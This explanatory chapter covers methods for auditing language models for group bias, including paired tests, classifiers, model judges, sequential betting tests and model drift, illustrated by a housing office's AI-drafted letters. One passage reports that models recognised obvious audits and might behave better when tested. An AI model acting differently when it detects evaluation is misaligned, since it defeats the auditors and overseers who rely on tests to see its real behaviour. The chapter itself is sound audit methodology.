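Paired tests on real care records have found bias that a reader of single texts would miss. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London. A language model created a version of each description with the gender reversed. Rickman dropped records in which a swap would change the situation, such as those mentioning domestic violence or a mastectomy, and kept only pairs whose sentences matched in number and length. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

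Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences. Google's Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8% more about mental health. It described men's circumstances or medical histories as "complex" more often, using the word 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". Almost none of the gap came from invented illnesses. Rickman looked for diagnoses that appeared in a summary but not in the record, and found 18 cases in about 1.6 million opportunities.

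A care manager could read the woman's summary and find nothing false in it. But councils allocate care according to need, so a summary that plays down her illnesses could lead to her getting less help. Rickman compared only the texts and did not measure whether the differences affected care decisions. Both models date from 2024, but the contrast between them still shows that finding no bias in one model is little evidence that another is unbiased, even one of similar size and age.

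Group bias can also come in through how people write. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' questions in nine ways without changing the medical facts. They swapped or removed gender, made the tone more uncertain or more colourful, and added exclamation marks, typing errors, extra spaces or unusual capitals. Four models, including GPT-4, answered each version three times. The researchers compared the resulting changes in advice with the changes that occurred when they repeated the original question.

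Models changed their advice on whether to manage the problem at home about seven percentage points more often after an alteration than after a repeat. Colourful language had the largest effect, at about 13 points. Errors in which a model told someone who needed medical attention to manage at home rose by about four points. Gourabathina and colleagues found that, under most of the alterations, women were more likely than men to lose a recommendation to see a clinician that they should have received.

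Something similar would happen at a housing office if tenants who write hesitantly got weaker replies than those who write like solicitors. This would mostly affect people with less education or less English, even though no name or ethnic marker was involved.

### Tests that found small gaps or none

Early research mostly found bias. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review published in February 2025, reported that 93.7% of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias found it. In one, recommendation letters written by GPT-3.5 described men as assertive and independent more often than women. But OpenAI's own 2024 study of users' names found no significant difference in the quality of GPT-4o-mini's responses between names associated with different genders or races, according to Wang, Clark and Peña (2026) in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*.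 Rates of harmful gender stereotypes were below 1% for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Wang and colleagues tested three small open models on typical library emails, such as a request for help uploading a CV. They varied the sender's name across 12 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity and had the models write 15,000 replies. They then trained programs to guess the sender's group from the 50 most frequent content words in the replies. If the programs guess no better than chance, the replies to different groups look alike, at least in those words.

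None of the 18 tests for race or ethnicity found a significant difference. The tests for sex found one only when Llama 3.1 answered as a university librarian. It opened with "Dear" and the sender's name in 66.1% of replies to women and 48.4% of replies to men. Wang and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which human librarians gave less complete and less courteous answers to queries signed with African American or Arab-sounding names, although a 2023 study found largely equal service.

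The library result is weaker than it looks, because guessing a person's group from the words in a message is a poor way to detect harmful gaps. Suppose a program guesses "group A" whenever a housing office reply mentions the right to appeal and "group B" whenever it doesn't. It would be right 90% of the time for A and 16% for B, or 53% overall if the groups are of equal size. That is only three points better than chance, even though 60 more tenants per 1,000 in group B than in group A would miss a useful reminder. The harmless difference in greetings was much easier to detect.

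Bank complaints are closer to the housing office's post. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two models rewrite 1,000 complaints from a US public database in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, places, education and social status. Priest told the models to preserve every fact. Three AI systems then decided whether each complainant should get nothing, a non-monetary remedy or money. Complaints written in styles that suggested an older, college-educated or better-off writer got slightly better outcomes. The largest gap in the share receiving money was 0.47 percentage points, between college-educated and high-school styles.

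The problem was larger for individual complainants. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the system. Shifts in opposite directions cancel out in a group average, so a system can look nearly fair when groups are compared even if whether a complainant is paid depends on their wording.

Priest also checked that the test could detect an effect. Changing relevant facts, such as by adding a documented bank error, shifted the decisions by at least 49 times the largest difference between styles. Without such a check, a finding of no bias might only mean that the test was insensitive. The housing office could plant a bias by instructing a copy of its system to drop the reminder from some of version B's replies, then see whether the paired test detects it.

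In the pain study, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in November 2026, some in several settings, on 56 cases with patients of four races and both sexes. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after the correction. Every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less precise, and the first part of the research could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. One configuration offered a white male patient the higher opioid dose in 6% of its responses, and another offered it to the same patient in 93%.

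The models in that study filled in a short form with a rating and a drug, and did not write to patients. A model that gives everyone the same rating might still explain it more fully to some patients than to others. The 2026 results are good evidence that large gaps are no longer typical in tasks like these, but they don't rule out a six-point gap in a particular housing office's system, which has its own instruction and records.

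### What a name stands for

Most paired tests use names, which are convenient but imprecise. *AgentFairBench* (2026) points out that some names signal race more strongly than others, and that names also suggest social class. If replies to "Jamal" are worse than replies to "Greg", the cause could be race, class or something peculiar to those two names. Using several names for each group, as Young and Matthews advise, addresses the last possibility but doesn't separate race from class.

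Names cause a different problem when an office uses them to sort real tenants into groups. Wang and colleagues note that 95.2% of Americans with the surname Wang are recorded as Asian, but most surnames are less informative. Suppose the housing office guesses from names and gets one tenant in five wrong in each of two equally large groups. The true gap of six points then appears as 3.6 points, and the office needs about 1,370 replies per group instead of 490 to detect it.

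The marker used to signal a user's group can even reverse the result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and the law. They signalled that the user was Black or white by first name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. Names and earlier conversations usually produced little or no average difference between the groups, while dialect and explicit statements often produced a difference. GPT-5.2's legal advice looked more favourable to Black users with some markers and less favourable with others.

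Tonneau and colleagues conclude that models respond to particular signals in the text more than to a stable concept of a group. An office that tests only names therefore can't conclude that its system treats ethnic groups alike. Tenants also reveal their background through spelling, phrasing and what they mention about their lives, so the test letters should vary those too.

Measured bias can also depend on whether a model rates requests one at a time or ranks them side by side. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests but penalised some of them when ranking. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests that differed only in the applicant's name. They found an advantage in ratings about half the size the benchmark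 had reported. They could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the benchmark's in hiring, but not in lending or medical triage. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect they measured. The housing office's system answers one letter at a time, so the test should present letters the same way.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models nearly always recognised an obvious audit. A model might behave better when it detects a test, so auditors have a reason to use realistic letters rather than a bare template with the name swapped.

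### Classifiers for tone and toxicity

A trained classifier is a program that has learned from examples to sort texts into categories. To build one for rudeness, people label thousands of messages as rude or acceptable, and the program adjusts its internal weights until its scores match those labels as closely as possible. It then scores each new message, for example from 0 to 1, and the office flags those above a threshold. To look for group bias, the office compares average scores or flag rates across groups, or between the two halves of a paired test.

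Classifiers are fast and need little enough computing power to run on every draft, and they work best on open insults. The human labels they learn from are less reliable for subtler language. In their survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) describe research in which annotators agreed only moderately about implicitly toxic statements. They also cite "Sorry, I cannot do it for you", the kind of sentence housing offices write every day, which listeners can take as neutral or abusive depending on the speaker's tone.

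Developers increasingly use language models to label text, and these models have their own biases. Kath and colleagues report that models trained mainly to follow instructions tended to label too little text as abusive, while models tuned for safety using human feedback, such as GPT-3.5, labelled too much. A classifier trained on either set of labels could inherit the same bias.

A classifier can over-flag a dialect for the same reason. If annotators mistake an unfamiliar dialect's ordinary expressions for hostility, the classifier will learn to associate those expressions with abuse. Language models can have a similar bias. Wang and colleagues describe work by Hofmann and colleagues in which models linked people who use African American English to lower-status jobs and judged them more harshly in criminal cases, although the same models described African Americans favourably when race was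 mentioned openly. AI-drafted letters are mostly in standard English, so the risk is greatest when a filter also checks the tenant's letter or when the reply quotes it. The office can test for this bias by running harmless sentences through the filter in standard English and the other dialect.

Rickman ran this kind of check before measuring sentiment, the degree to which a text sounds positive or negative. One of three candidate classifiers gave significantly different scores to the original records and their gender-swapped copies, so Rickman discarded it. The other two passed, but the correlation between their scores was only 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

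Sentiment scores can also mislead. Both remaining classifiers rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than those of men, partly because the women's summaries contained less about illness. Someone who saw only the scores might wrongly conclude that men were treated worse.

Word counts have a similar weakness. *Large Language Models for Breast and Cervical Cancers Communication* describes a tool called GenBit, which scores how strongly the words in a text lean towards one gender:

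score = average over all words w of |log [P(w | male context) / P(w | female context)]|

A word that is equally common in both contexts adds nothing to the score, and a word that is twice as common in one adds log 2, or about 0.69. The score can reveal that information about breast cancer leaves out men, who can also get the disease. But accurate advice about cervical screening necessarily uses some words mostly in connection with women, and the score cannot distinguish that from a stereotype.

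The biases an office finds can depend on what it measures. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), GPT-4 and a Llama model answered all 30 requests for advice from each of eight identity groups, so their refusal rates showed no bias. Their answers did differ in tone and framing. A polite letter that gave a tenant the wrong appeal deadline would still score well on all of these measures.

### Model judges with a written rubric

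A model judge can check content more directly. The office first writes a rubric, a list of specific questions such as "Does the reply mention the right to appeal?" and "Does the deadline match the current policy?" It gives the judge the tenant's letter, the relevant records, the draft and the rubric, and asks it to answer each question and cite the passage that supports its answer. Staff grade a sample of the same drafts without seeing the judge's answers. If their answers to a question differ from the judge's, staff revise the rubric or stop using the judge for that question. The judge grades the remaining drafts only after this check.

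Judges can handle paraphrase, which simpler programs often miss. A search for the word "appeal" would overlook "you can ask a different officer to look at this decision again", but a judge would probably count it. This makes judges useful for scoring the outcomes of paired tests that are too large for staff to score by hand.

However, the judge may itself be biased. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 models that graded 3,000 real call transcripts on questions such as whether the agent had acknowledged the customer's concern. They changed details that should not matter, including the agent's name, religion, politeness and past scores. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the yes-or-no verdicts flipped. Information about past performance had the largest effect, flipping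 up to 16.4% of verdicts. Telling the models to be fair helped only a little.

Some of those flips may be noise, because a flip rate also counts changes that the judge would have made on a second reading of the same transcript. Even so, a judge doesn't need the tenant's name to check an appeal deadline, so the office should remove the name first.

Errors by the judge can hide a gap or create one. Suppose letters to both groups mention the right to appeal in 90% of cases, but the judge detects 95% of the mentions in letters to group A and 89% in letters to group B, perhaps because group B's letters use simpler phrasing. It will report 85.5% against 80.1%, a gap of more than five percentage points where none exists. If it misses mentions equally often in both groups, a real gap will look smaller than it is. Staff therefore need to check the judge's accuracy separately for each group.

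A judge may also share the faults of the model it grades. Two models trained on similar text can both rate the same wrong sentence as plausible, and two copies of one model almost certainly will. Gourabathina and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to classify the advice from all four models in their experiment, including Llama 3 8B itself. They checked its labels by hand and list using a model for this work as a limitation. The risk is smaller when the judge only extracts a fact, such as whether the reply recommends a visit, than when it decides whether the advice is good.

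Picking judges from other developers avoids the most obvious overlap but doesn't make them reliable, because judges that catch blatant errors can still disagree about nearly every subtle one. Priest used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, neither of which had made the decisions under test, to look for rewritten complaints in which a fact had changed enough to affect the remedy. Both caught at least 98% of deliberately altered complaints. On the ordinary rewrites, Claude flagged 3.3% and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%, after weighting to represent all the complaints. They gave the same verdict on 84.5% of the texts they checked, but two judges who rarely flag anything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement.

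### False alarms when faults are rare

A filter with good error rates can still be wrong about most of the drafts it flags. Suppose the housing office runs its 10,000 monthly drafts through a filter that catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It flags 400 of the 500 faulty drafts and 475 of the 9,500 sound ones, so about 46% of its 875 flags are right. The other 100 faulty drafts go through unflagged.

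The reason is the base rate, the share of drafts that are faulty to begin with. Sound drafts outnumber faulty ones by 19 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many flags. In general:

share of flags that are right = (catch rate × base rate) / [catch rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

If a better model cut the number of faulty drafts to 100, the same filter would flag 80 of them along with 495 sound ones, and only 14% of its flags would be right. The filter's error rates would be unchanged, but staff who find about six false alarms for every real error may stop taking the flags seriously.

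Raising the threshold makes each flag more likely to be correct but lets more errors through. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for reviewers, a filter of the same ability with a false alarm rate of 1% would catch about 56% of the faulty drafts. It would raise about 375 flags, three quarters of them correct, and miss about 220 errors. As with reviewers, the best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

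Accuracy, which suppliers often quote, is a poor guide here. The original filter classifies 94.25% of drafts correctly, but a program that never flags anything would classify 95% correctly.

An average false alarm rate can also hide group bias in the filter. Suppose a tenth of the sound drafts answer tenants who write in a dialect that the filter handles badly. If it wrongly flags 14% of those 950 drafts and 4% of the other 8,550, it produces 133 and 342 false alarms. The total is still 475, or 5%, but the filter would cause unequal treatment, because the office would wrongly hold up replies to these tenants more than three times as often as replies to others.

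A filter that examines drafts one at a time will miss the gap in appeal reminders, because each draft is acceptable on its own. Finding the gap requires comparing groups, and someone then has to decide what the comparison means.

### Choosing the groups and judging the differences

Staff have to choose which groups to compare before software can help. Ethnicity and sex are common choices, but a housing office might have more reason to worry about disabled tenants, people with little English or those who write by hand. Bias can also affect a combination of groups. Replies to women and to Black tenants might look fine on average while replies to Black women are worse. Testing every combination takes far more letters, and each extra comparison raises the risk of a false finding.

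They also have to say which differences are unjust. A shorter, simpler letter is good service to someone who has asked for plain English, but condescending if it goes to everyone with a foreign name. Wang and colleagues argue that librarians and community members, not the software, should judge whether a pattern is a reasonable accommodation or a bias. Tenants could do the same for the housing office, and would probably notice slights that its staff would miss.

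People still have to judge how large a gap must be before it matters. US regulators screen hiring decisions with the "four-fifths rule", which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's. Group B's rate of 84% is 93% of group A's, so the housing office would pass comfortably. But in the same letters, 16% of group B's tenants go without the reminder against 10% of group A's, so group B's tenants are 60% more likely to miss out. Priest used the rule only as a rough yardstick and noted that smaller gaps can still count as unlawful adverse impact.

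Fixing a gap requires judgement too, because a remedy that works for one system can backfire in another. Priest had a model rewrite every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education and social-status gaps by about 90%. In another of the three systems, it reversed the age and education gaps, so the styles that system had favoured did slightly worse. The rewriting also did not make decisions on individual complaints noticeably more consistent.

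The housing office could close the gap by adding a standard sentence about appeals to every reply of this kind, using a template that doesn't depend on what the model writes. This would be better than dropping the reminder from some of group A's letters, which would also satisfy the paired test but help nobody.

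## Continuous auditing of a model that keeps changing

Suppose the housing office adds the standard sentence about appeals, repeats its paired test and finds that the six-point gap has disappeared. That result describes the system on the day of the test. Two months later, someone in the office may have edited the template, or the supplier may have replaced the model that writes the rest of the letter. The office would have to test again to know whether the gap has come back.

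### Audits, monitoring and continuous audits

A one-off audit compares a system with a stated standard on a particular date. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing as systematically and independently gathering and evaluating evidence about an entity's actions or properties, and communicating the results to the people concerned. For example, an outside firm might read 1,000 of the housing office's replies in May and report that 1.4% misstated an appeal deadline, which is below the office's limit of 2%.

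Monitoring tracks figures over time, whether or not there is a standard for judging them. A dashboard can show the office how many replies went out each week and how many tenants wrote back to complain. It can show complaints rising from 40 to 55, but the office may not have decided whether 55 is too many or who should act on it.

Continuous auditing checks a system against a set standard, as an audit does, but repeatedly, as monitoring does. The office writes down the 2% limit, checks a sample of replies against it every week, keeps the evidence and reports any breach to someone who can act. Because this requires constant access to the logs, organisations mostly do it themselves, which makes it harder to achieve the independence that Mökander and colleagues require. The office can restore some independence by giving the job to staff who don't run the reply system and having an outsider check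 their methods once a year.

Continuous auditing comes from accounting. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018; a reprint of a 1991 paper) describes a system that AT&T Bell Laboratories developed for internal auditors who had to examine large, paperless, real-time systems. It collected key figures from those systems and displayed them on the auditor's workstation. In 2022 Minkkinen and colleagues extended the idea to AI. As Facchini (2026) recounts in *Auditing a Moving Target*, they argued that periodic audits are ill-suited to systems that change, and proposed near-real-time checks inside the organisation that operates the system. Letters are harder to audit this way than accounts, because an invoice paid twice is plainly an error, but someone has to decide what makes a letter faulty before software can count faulty letters.

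Mökander and colleagues divide language model audits into three layers. Governance audits examine the company that develops the model, model audits examine the model before its release, and application audits examine a product built on it. The housing office can only do an application audit. Its supplier may be able to show that the model rarely insults anyone, but not that the model finds the current appeals policy in this office's files. Mökander and colleagues argue that the findings from each layer need to inform the others. If the office finds that a new model gives worse answers to people who write in simple English, the supplier needs to know, because other customers probably have the same problem.

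### Where drift comes from

A reply system can change even if the office leaves it alone. Facchini distinguishes two ways a supplier can cause this. In version drift, the model stays the same but the supplier changes how it runs, for instance by altering a safety filter or a default setting. In product drift, the supplier retires the model or puts a different one behind the same name. The office can also cause drift by editing the model's instruction. Tenants' letters change too, as when a rent rise brings hundreds of questions about hardship.

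Drift in language models is hard to predict. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with older medical systems, which learned one task from one set of patients and could be expected to get worse as the patients changed. A general-purpose model isn't trained for a particular hospital's patients, so there is no reason to assume the same steady decline. Its behaviour can still differ between groups of patients, and its performance depends on the instructions it receives and how current its knowledge is.

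New releases of a model aren't reliably better than old ones. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested three successive releases from each of four families of open models on truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores moved by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one release to the next, compared with about 2.2 points in a simulation without real change, and 47.5% of the changes were for the worse. On one test of social bias, the Qwen family's score rose from 40.7% to 65.0% and then fell to 43.0%. The models were small, and four of the five tests were non-standard versions, so the figures may not apply to the models an office would rent. But they are a good reason not to assume that an old model's test results apply to its replacement.

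### The audit cycle

The cycle starts with a log of every reply. The housing office stores the tenant's letter, the records the system fetched, the draft, the version sent, and the exact model name that the supplier's system returned. If errors jump on a Wednesday, staff can check whether the model, the instruction or a policy file changed on Tuesday. The log contains personal information, so the office also has to limit who can read it and how long the entries are kept.

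Next, the office draws a sample. Suppose 500 replies a week state an appeal deadline, and software picks 200 of them at random. A caseworker shouldn't choose them, because people tend to pick ones that are easy to check. Serious but rare cases, such as eviction letters, need a separate sample, since a random one would contain only a few.

Software or staff then score each reply, here by comparing its deadline with the current policy. If a model judge does the scoring, it can drift too, so an apparent rise in errors may come from a change in the judge. The office can check this by having the judge rescore an old batch of letters. If the scores have changed, the problem is at least partly in the scoring.

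If the error rate is at the 2% limit, a weekly sample of 200 contains four errors on average, and nine or more in only about 2% of weeks. If the office sets the alarm at nine errors, it will catch a sudden jump to an 8% error rate in about 98% of weeks, but a rise to 3% in only about 15%. Staff therefore also need to add up the results of several weeks to notice a gradual increase in the error rate.

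An alarm should go to a named person with the authority to stop the system, rather than to a shared inbox, where everyone can assume that someone else has dealt with it. That person might require human approval for deadline letters again while colleagues look for the cause. The office should also correct the letters already sent, using the log to find every tenant who received a wrong deadline and write to them again.

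Before switching automatic sending back on, the office repeats the test. It should use both the letters that revealed the fault and new ones, because a fix may work only on the examples that prompted it. It should also rerun its other tests, since an instruction that improves how the model handles deadlines could make it leave out something else.

### Pooling errors across tasks

Organisations often use one model for several tasks, and a fault may be too rare in each task for anyone to notice. Kellogg and colleagues therefore propose capability-based monitoring, which groups tasks by the skill they require, such as summarising or translating. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' stays, write notes from consultations and draft discharge instructions. Each task produces a few reports of missing information. When staff combine the reports, they see that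 the omissions occur when the input is too long, and they fix the problem in all three tasks by shortening the input first.

Suppose the housing office uses one model for replies, case summaries and public notices, and the model normally omits something important in 2% of texts for each task. Staff check 150 texts per task and find six omissions in each sample instead of the expected three. If the omission rate hadn't changed, a given sample would still contain six or more omissions about 8% of the time, so one sample alone is weak evidence of a change. Combining the samples gives stronger evidence, because 18 or more omissions in 450 texts would occur only about 0.5% of the time at the normal rate.

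Pooling can also hide a fault. If omissions double only in the public notices, the combined total is 12 instead of nine, but a total of 12 or more would occur by chance about 20% of the time even if nothing had changed. The office should therefore keep the separate figures as well.

Kellogg and colleagues suggest having model judges screen outputs frequently and people review the flagged cases. They acknowledge that nobody has fully worked out the list of capabilities, how often to check or what should trigger an alarm, and that very risky uses will probably still need their own monitoring. They illustrate the proposal but report no trial of whether it catches more errors than checking each task separately.

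### Using fresh material

An office that repeats the same 500 test letters every month can compare results directly, but the letters gradually become less useful. Staff may adjust the instruction until those letters come out well, and if the test is public, developers may train models on it. *GPF-LIVENEWS* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by building each round of tests from new BBC and Reuters stories.

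They combine each story with 42 identities, such as "Muslim", "student" or "rural American", and seven types of question, including how the story affects the user and what actions or policies would matter to them. That makes 294 prompts per story for each model. Software then compares the answers that different identities received to the same question about the same story, with one score for differences in content and another for differences in emotional tone.

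In 12 rounds with 23 models, questions about actions and policies produced the largest differences in content, while differences in tone varied little between types of question. Some models were steady from one batch of stories to the next, but others, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, varied widely, so testing on a single batch could have misled.

To check the scores, Haque and colleagues leave out the identity, replace it with a neutral label such as "Group A", or repeat the same prompt to measure random variation. If the answers for "Group A" and "Group B" differ as much as those for real identities, the score probably reflects the prompt's wording.

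A high score doesn't mean a model is biased, because a student and a pensioner who ask how a pension reform affects them should get different answers. The content score is also crude. It compares weighted word counts, so two answers that make the same point in different words can appear very different. Haque and colleagues didn't have people judge the answers, and they recommend using the scores only to decide which cases a person should examine.

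The housing office could use both a fixed set of test letters and a new set each month. Reusing the same letters shows whether the system has changed. The new letters, made from recent correspondence with the personal details removed, show how the system handles what tenants are writing about now.

### False alarms from repeated tests

Repeating a test raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the office checks for a gap between two groups every month, using new letters and the usual 5% level, and the system treats both groups alike. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

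1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

If an office tests each week's letters for bias with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 93%. If it instead tests all the year's letters to date each month, the chance is about 20% because the tests overlap, which is still four times the intended 5%.

The office could make each monthly test stricter by dividing the 5% significance level by 12. The resulting level of about 0.42% would keep the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5%. But the office would need about 860 replies from each group, instead of 490, to have an 80% chance of detecting the six-point gap in appeal reminders in a given month. It would also have to decide in advance how many tests to run, which is awkward for a system with no planned end date.

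### A test that permits constant checking

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that auditors can check after every reply without raising the false alarm rate. They imagine a sceptic who bets that the system is unfair. She starts with a wealth of 1 and looks at replies in pairs, one to a tenant from each group. For each pair, d is group A's score minus group B's. It is 1 if only A's reply mentions the right to appeal, −1 if only B's does, and 0 if the replies agree. After each pair:

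new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λd)

Here λ is the share of her wealth that the auditor stakes, which in the simplest version she fixes beforehand. With λ = 0.25, her wealth grows by a quarter when only A's reply mentions the right, shrinks by a quarter when only B's does, and otherwise stays the same. She raises the alarm if her wealth reaches 20.

If the system treats both groups alike, her gains and losses balance on average, so her expected wealth stays at 1. Her wealth can never fall below zero, so she has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, since otherwise her expected wealth would be more than 1. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the test runs and however often she checks.

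Now suppose that replies to group A mention the right 90% of the time and replies to group B 84%. Only A's reply will mention it in 0.90 × 0.16, or 14.4%, of pairs, and only B's in 0.10 × 0.84, or 8.4%. The logarithm of her wealth then grows per pair by an average of:

0.144 × ln 1.25 + 0.084 × ln 0.75 ≈ 0.00797

Reaching 20 takes ln 20 / 0.00797, or roughly 380 pairs. By chance, about one test in ten would end within 130 pairs, and another one in ten would need more than 750. The office can get an answer sooner with test letters that differ only in a group marker. In its earlier paired test, version A's reply alone mentioned the right in 9% of pairs, and version B's alone in 3%. At those rates, the alarm would go off after about 260 pairs.

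Constant checking requires more data than a single test. For an 80% chance of an alarm, the office needs about 560 pairs of ordinary replies. A single test of fixed size would need 490 replies per group and would also detect a gap in group B's favour. To look for gaps in both directions, the office can run two bets side by side and raise the alarm when either reaches 40. The six-point gap would then take about 460 pairs.

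The right stake also depends on the size of the gap. Detecting a three-point gap would take about 2,800 pairs at λ = 0.25, because the sceptic loses too much in each unlucky stretch, but only about 1,400 at λ = 0.13. Since an auditor doesn't know the gap in advance, Chugg and colleagues start λ at zero and adjust it after each pair, using only the results so far.

Adjusting the stake also helps with drift. A sceptic who always bets a quarter of her wealth against a fair system will typically have only about a tenth of her starting wealth left after 400 pairs. If a six-point gap then opens, she needs nearly 670 more pairs to reach the alarm level of 20 times her starting wealth. With an adjustable stake, she bets little while there is no gap, so she loses less. The office could also start a new test whenever it learns of a new model version, but each new test has its own 5% risk of a false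 alarm. With four tests a year, raising the alarm level to 80 would keep the total risk for the year at 5%.

Chugg and colleagues tried their betting test on data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. Repeating an ordinary test without a correction caused far too many false alarms, and correcting it made detection slower. The betting test usually detected unfairness soonest for a given false alarm rate, including when they replaced a fair system with an unfair one after 400 steps.

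Their systems produced scores and yes-or-no decisions, not letters, but the test can use any outcome the office can express as a number between 0 and 1. The test can't correct for a judge that scores one group's letters less accurately.

With enough letters, the test will also detect gaps too small to matter. Chugg and colleagues give a version that tolerates gaps up to a size the office chooses, say two points. Detection then takes longer, roughly in proportion to 1 / (gap − tolerance)², so a six-point gap would take a bit more than twice as long to detect as with no tolerance.

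### An audit repeated after a year

All these tests depend on the office knowing what it is testing. Facchini examined what happens to an audit's findings when a supplier controls the model. In the experiment, language models played the part of a venture capital fund. They read a pitch for a start-up and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's university and name, with pronouns to match. Each name suggested a gender and one of six origins. The universities were either elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) or less prestigious ones in the same three countries.

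Each run put 216 profiles to a model 25 times each. Facchini made 248,400 calls to models from five providers in three rounds over 13 months, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. The September rounds used one pitch, and the October round used six. By the end, only one of the four original models was still available under its name through the same route:

| Original model | What happened to it | Average extra investment for elite founders, original | The same for the 2026 successor |
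|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Still available; OpenAI plans to shut it down in January 2027 | €16,950 | €24,987 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down in June 2026 | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Its host withdrew it from the service Facchini used in May 2026 | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it in May 2026 | €24,084 | €19,691 |

When Facchini sent GPT-4.1 the same prompts a year later, its premium for elite founders had fallen to €12,966, and an advantage for French names over white American ones had disappeared. Taken together, the changes in the nine effects Facchini measured were larger than chance would plausibly explain (p = 0.005), although no single change passed the strictest test. A further run five weeks later showed no detectable change. Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI altered how the model ran or replaced it, and the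 2025 responses don't identify which model produced them.

The successors also favoured elite founders, but to different degrees. DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its new model did so 33 points more often. Among funded founders, though, the gap in the amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have seen an improvement and missed the wider gap in who was funded. The housing office could make the same mistake if it only counted reminders of the right to appeal, because a new model might remind everyone but explain how to appeal only to some.

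The direction of the premium was more stable than its size. The premium was positive in all 16 runs that used the original pitch, and Facchini confirmed this direction in 33 of 36 combinations of six models and six pitches. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose by about €34,000 in five weeks, although the model's name stayed the same. With only one repeat run, Facchini can't say whether this was a lasting change or noise.

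Only OpenAI's old and new models could be tested on the same day. For the other three pairs, a year passed between the two measurements, which could account for part of the difference between old and new models. DeepSeek's, one of those three, was the only pair in which the change in the elite premium passed the strictest correction for multiple tests.

Facchini tested investment decisions, not messages. The premium was for university prestige, which is not a protected characteristic, and Facchini doesn't claim the premium was unfair. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of how much bias in letters changes in a year.

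Facchini's findings about suppliers apply more directly, because they affect anyone who rents these models. Facchini examined 43 passages from the public documents of the five providers and of the company that hosted DeepSeek's models. Notice periods for retiring a generally available model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each stated a six-month notice period but gave only three months' notice for the models in the study. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter notice. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same.

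Some changes came with no warning in the model's responses. On 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and a customer still using the old name would have had to read Google's changelog to find out.

Facchini recommends that organisations use fixed model versions where they can, record which model answered each request, and treat any notice of retirement or redirection as a reason for a new audit. These precautions are sensible but not sufficient, because the GPT-4.1 in the study was a fixed, dated version and its behaviour still changed. The housing office therefore also needs to rerun its fixed letters when nobody has announced a change. An office that runs an open model on its own computers can decide when the model changes, but it has to maintain the system itself.

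### Harm before the alarm

If the office learns of the six-point gap from ordinary replies after 380 pairs, about 23 more tenants in group B will have gone without the reminder than if the office had treated them like group A. The office could avoid this by running a paired test on a new model before using it, but only if it knows the change is coming.

How often to audit should depend on how quickly an error becomes irreversible. Suppose that 8% of the 500 weekly letters about appeals, or 40 letters, start giving tenants 28 days to appeal when the rule allows 14. With a weekly audit and a prompt correction, the office can reach almost all of these tenants while they still have time to appeal. With a monthly audit, those who received the wrong date in the first two weeks will have missed the deadline. If a mistake does harm within hours, such as telling someone with a gas leak to wait for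 an appointment, even a daily audit is too slow, and the office needs to check messages before sending them.

### Alarms that nobody acts on

After an audit detects a fault, someone still has to repair it. Kellogg and colleagues advise organisations to decide who is accountable for finding the cause when performance falls. Otherwise the housing team can blame the model and the supplier can blame the office's files while faulty letters keep going out. The division of control Facchini describes makes this worse, because the office is responsible for the letters but the supplier decides when the model changes.

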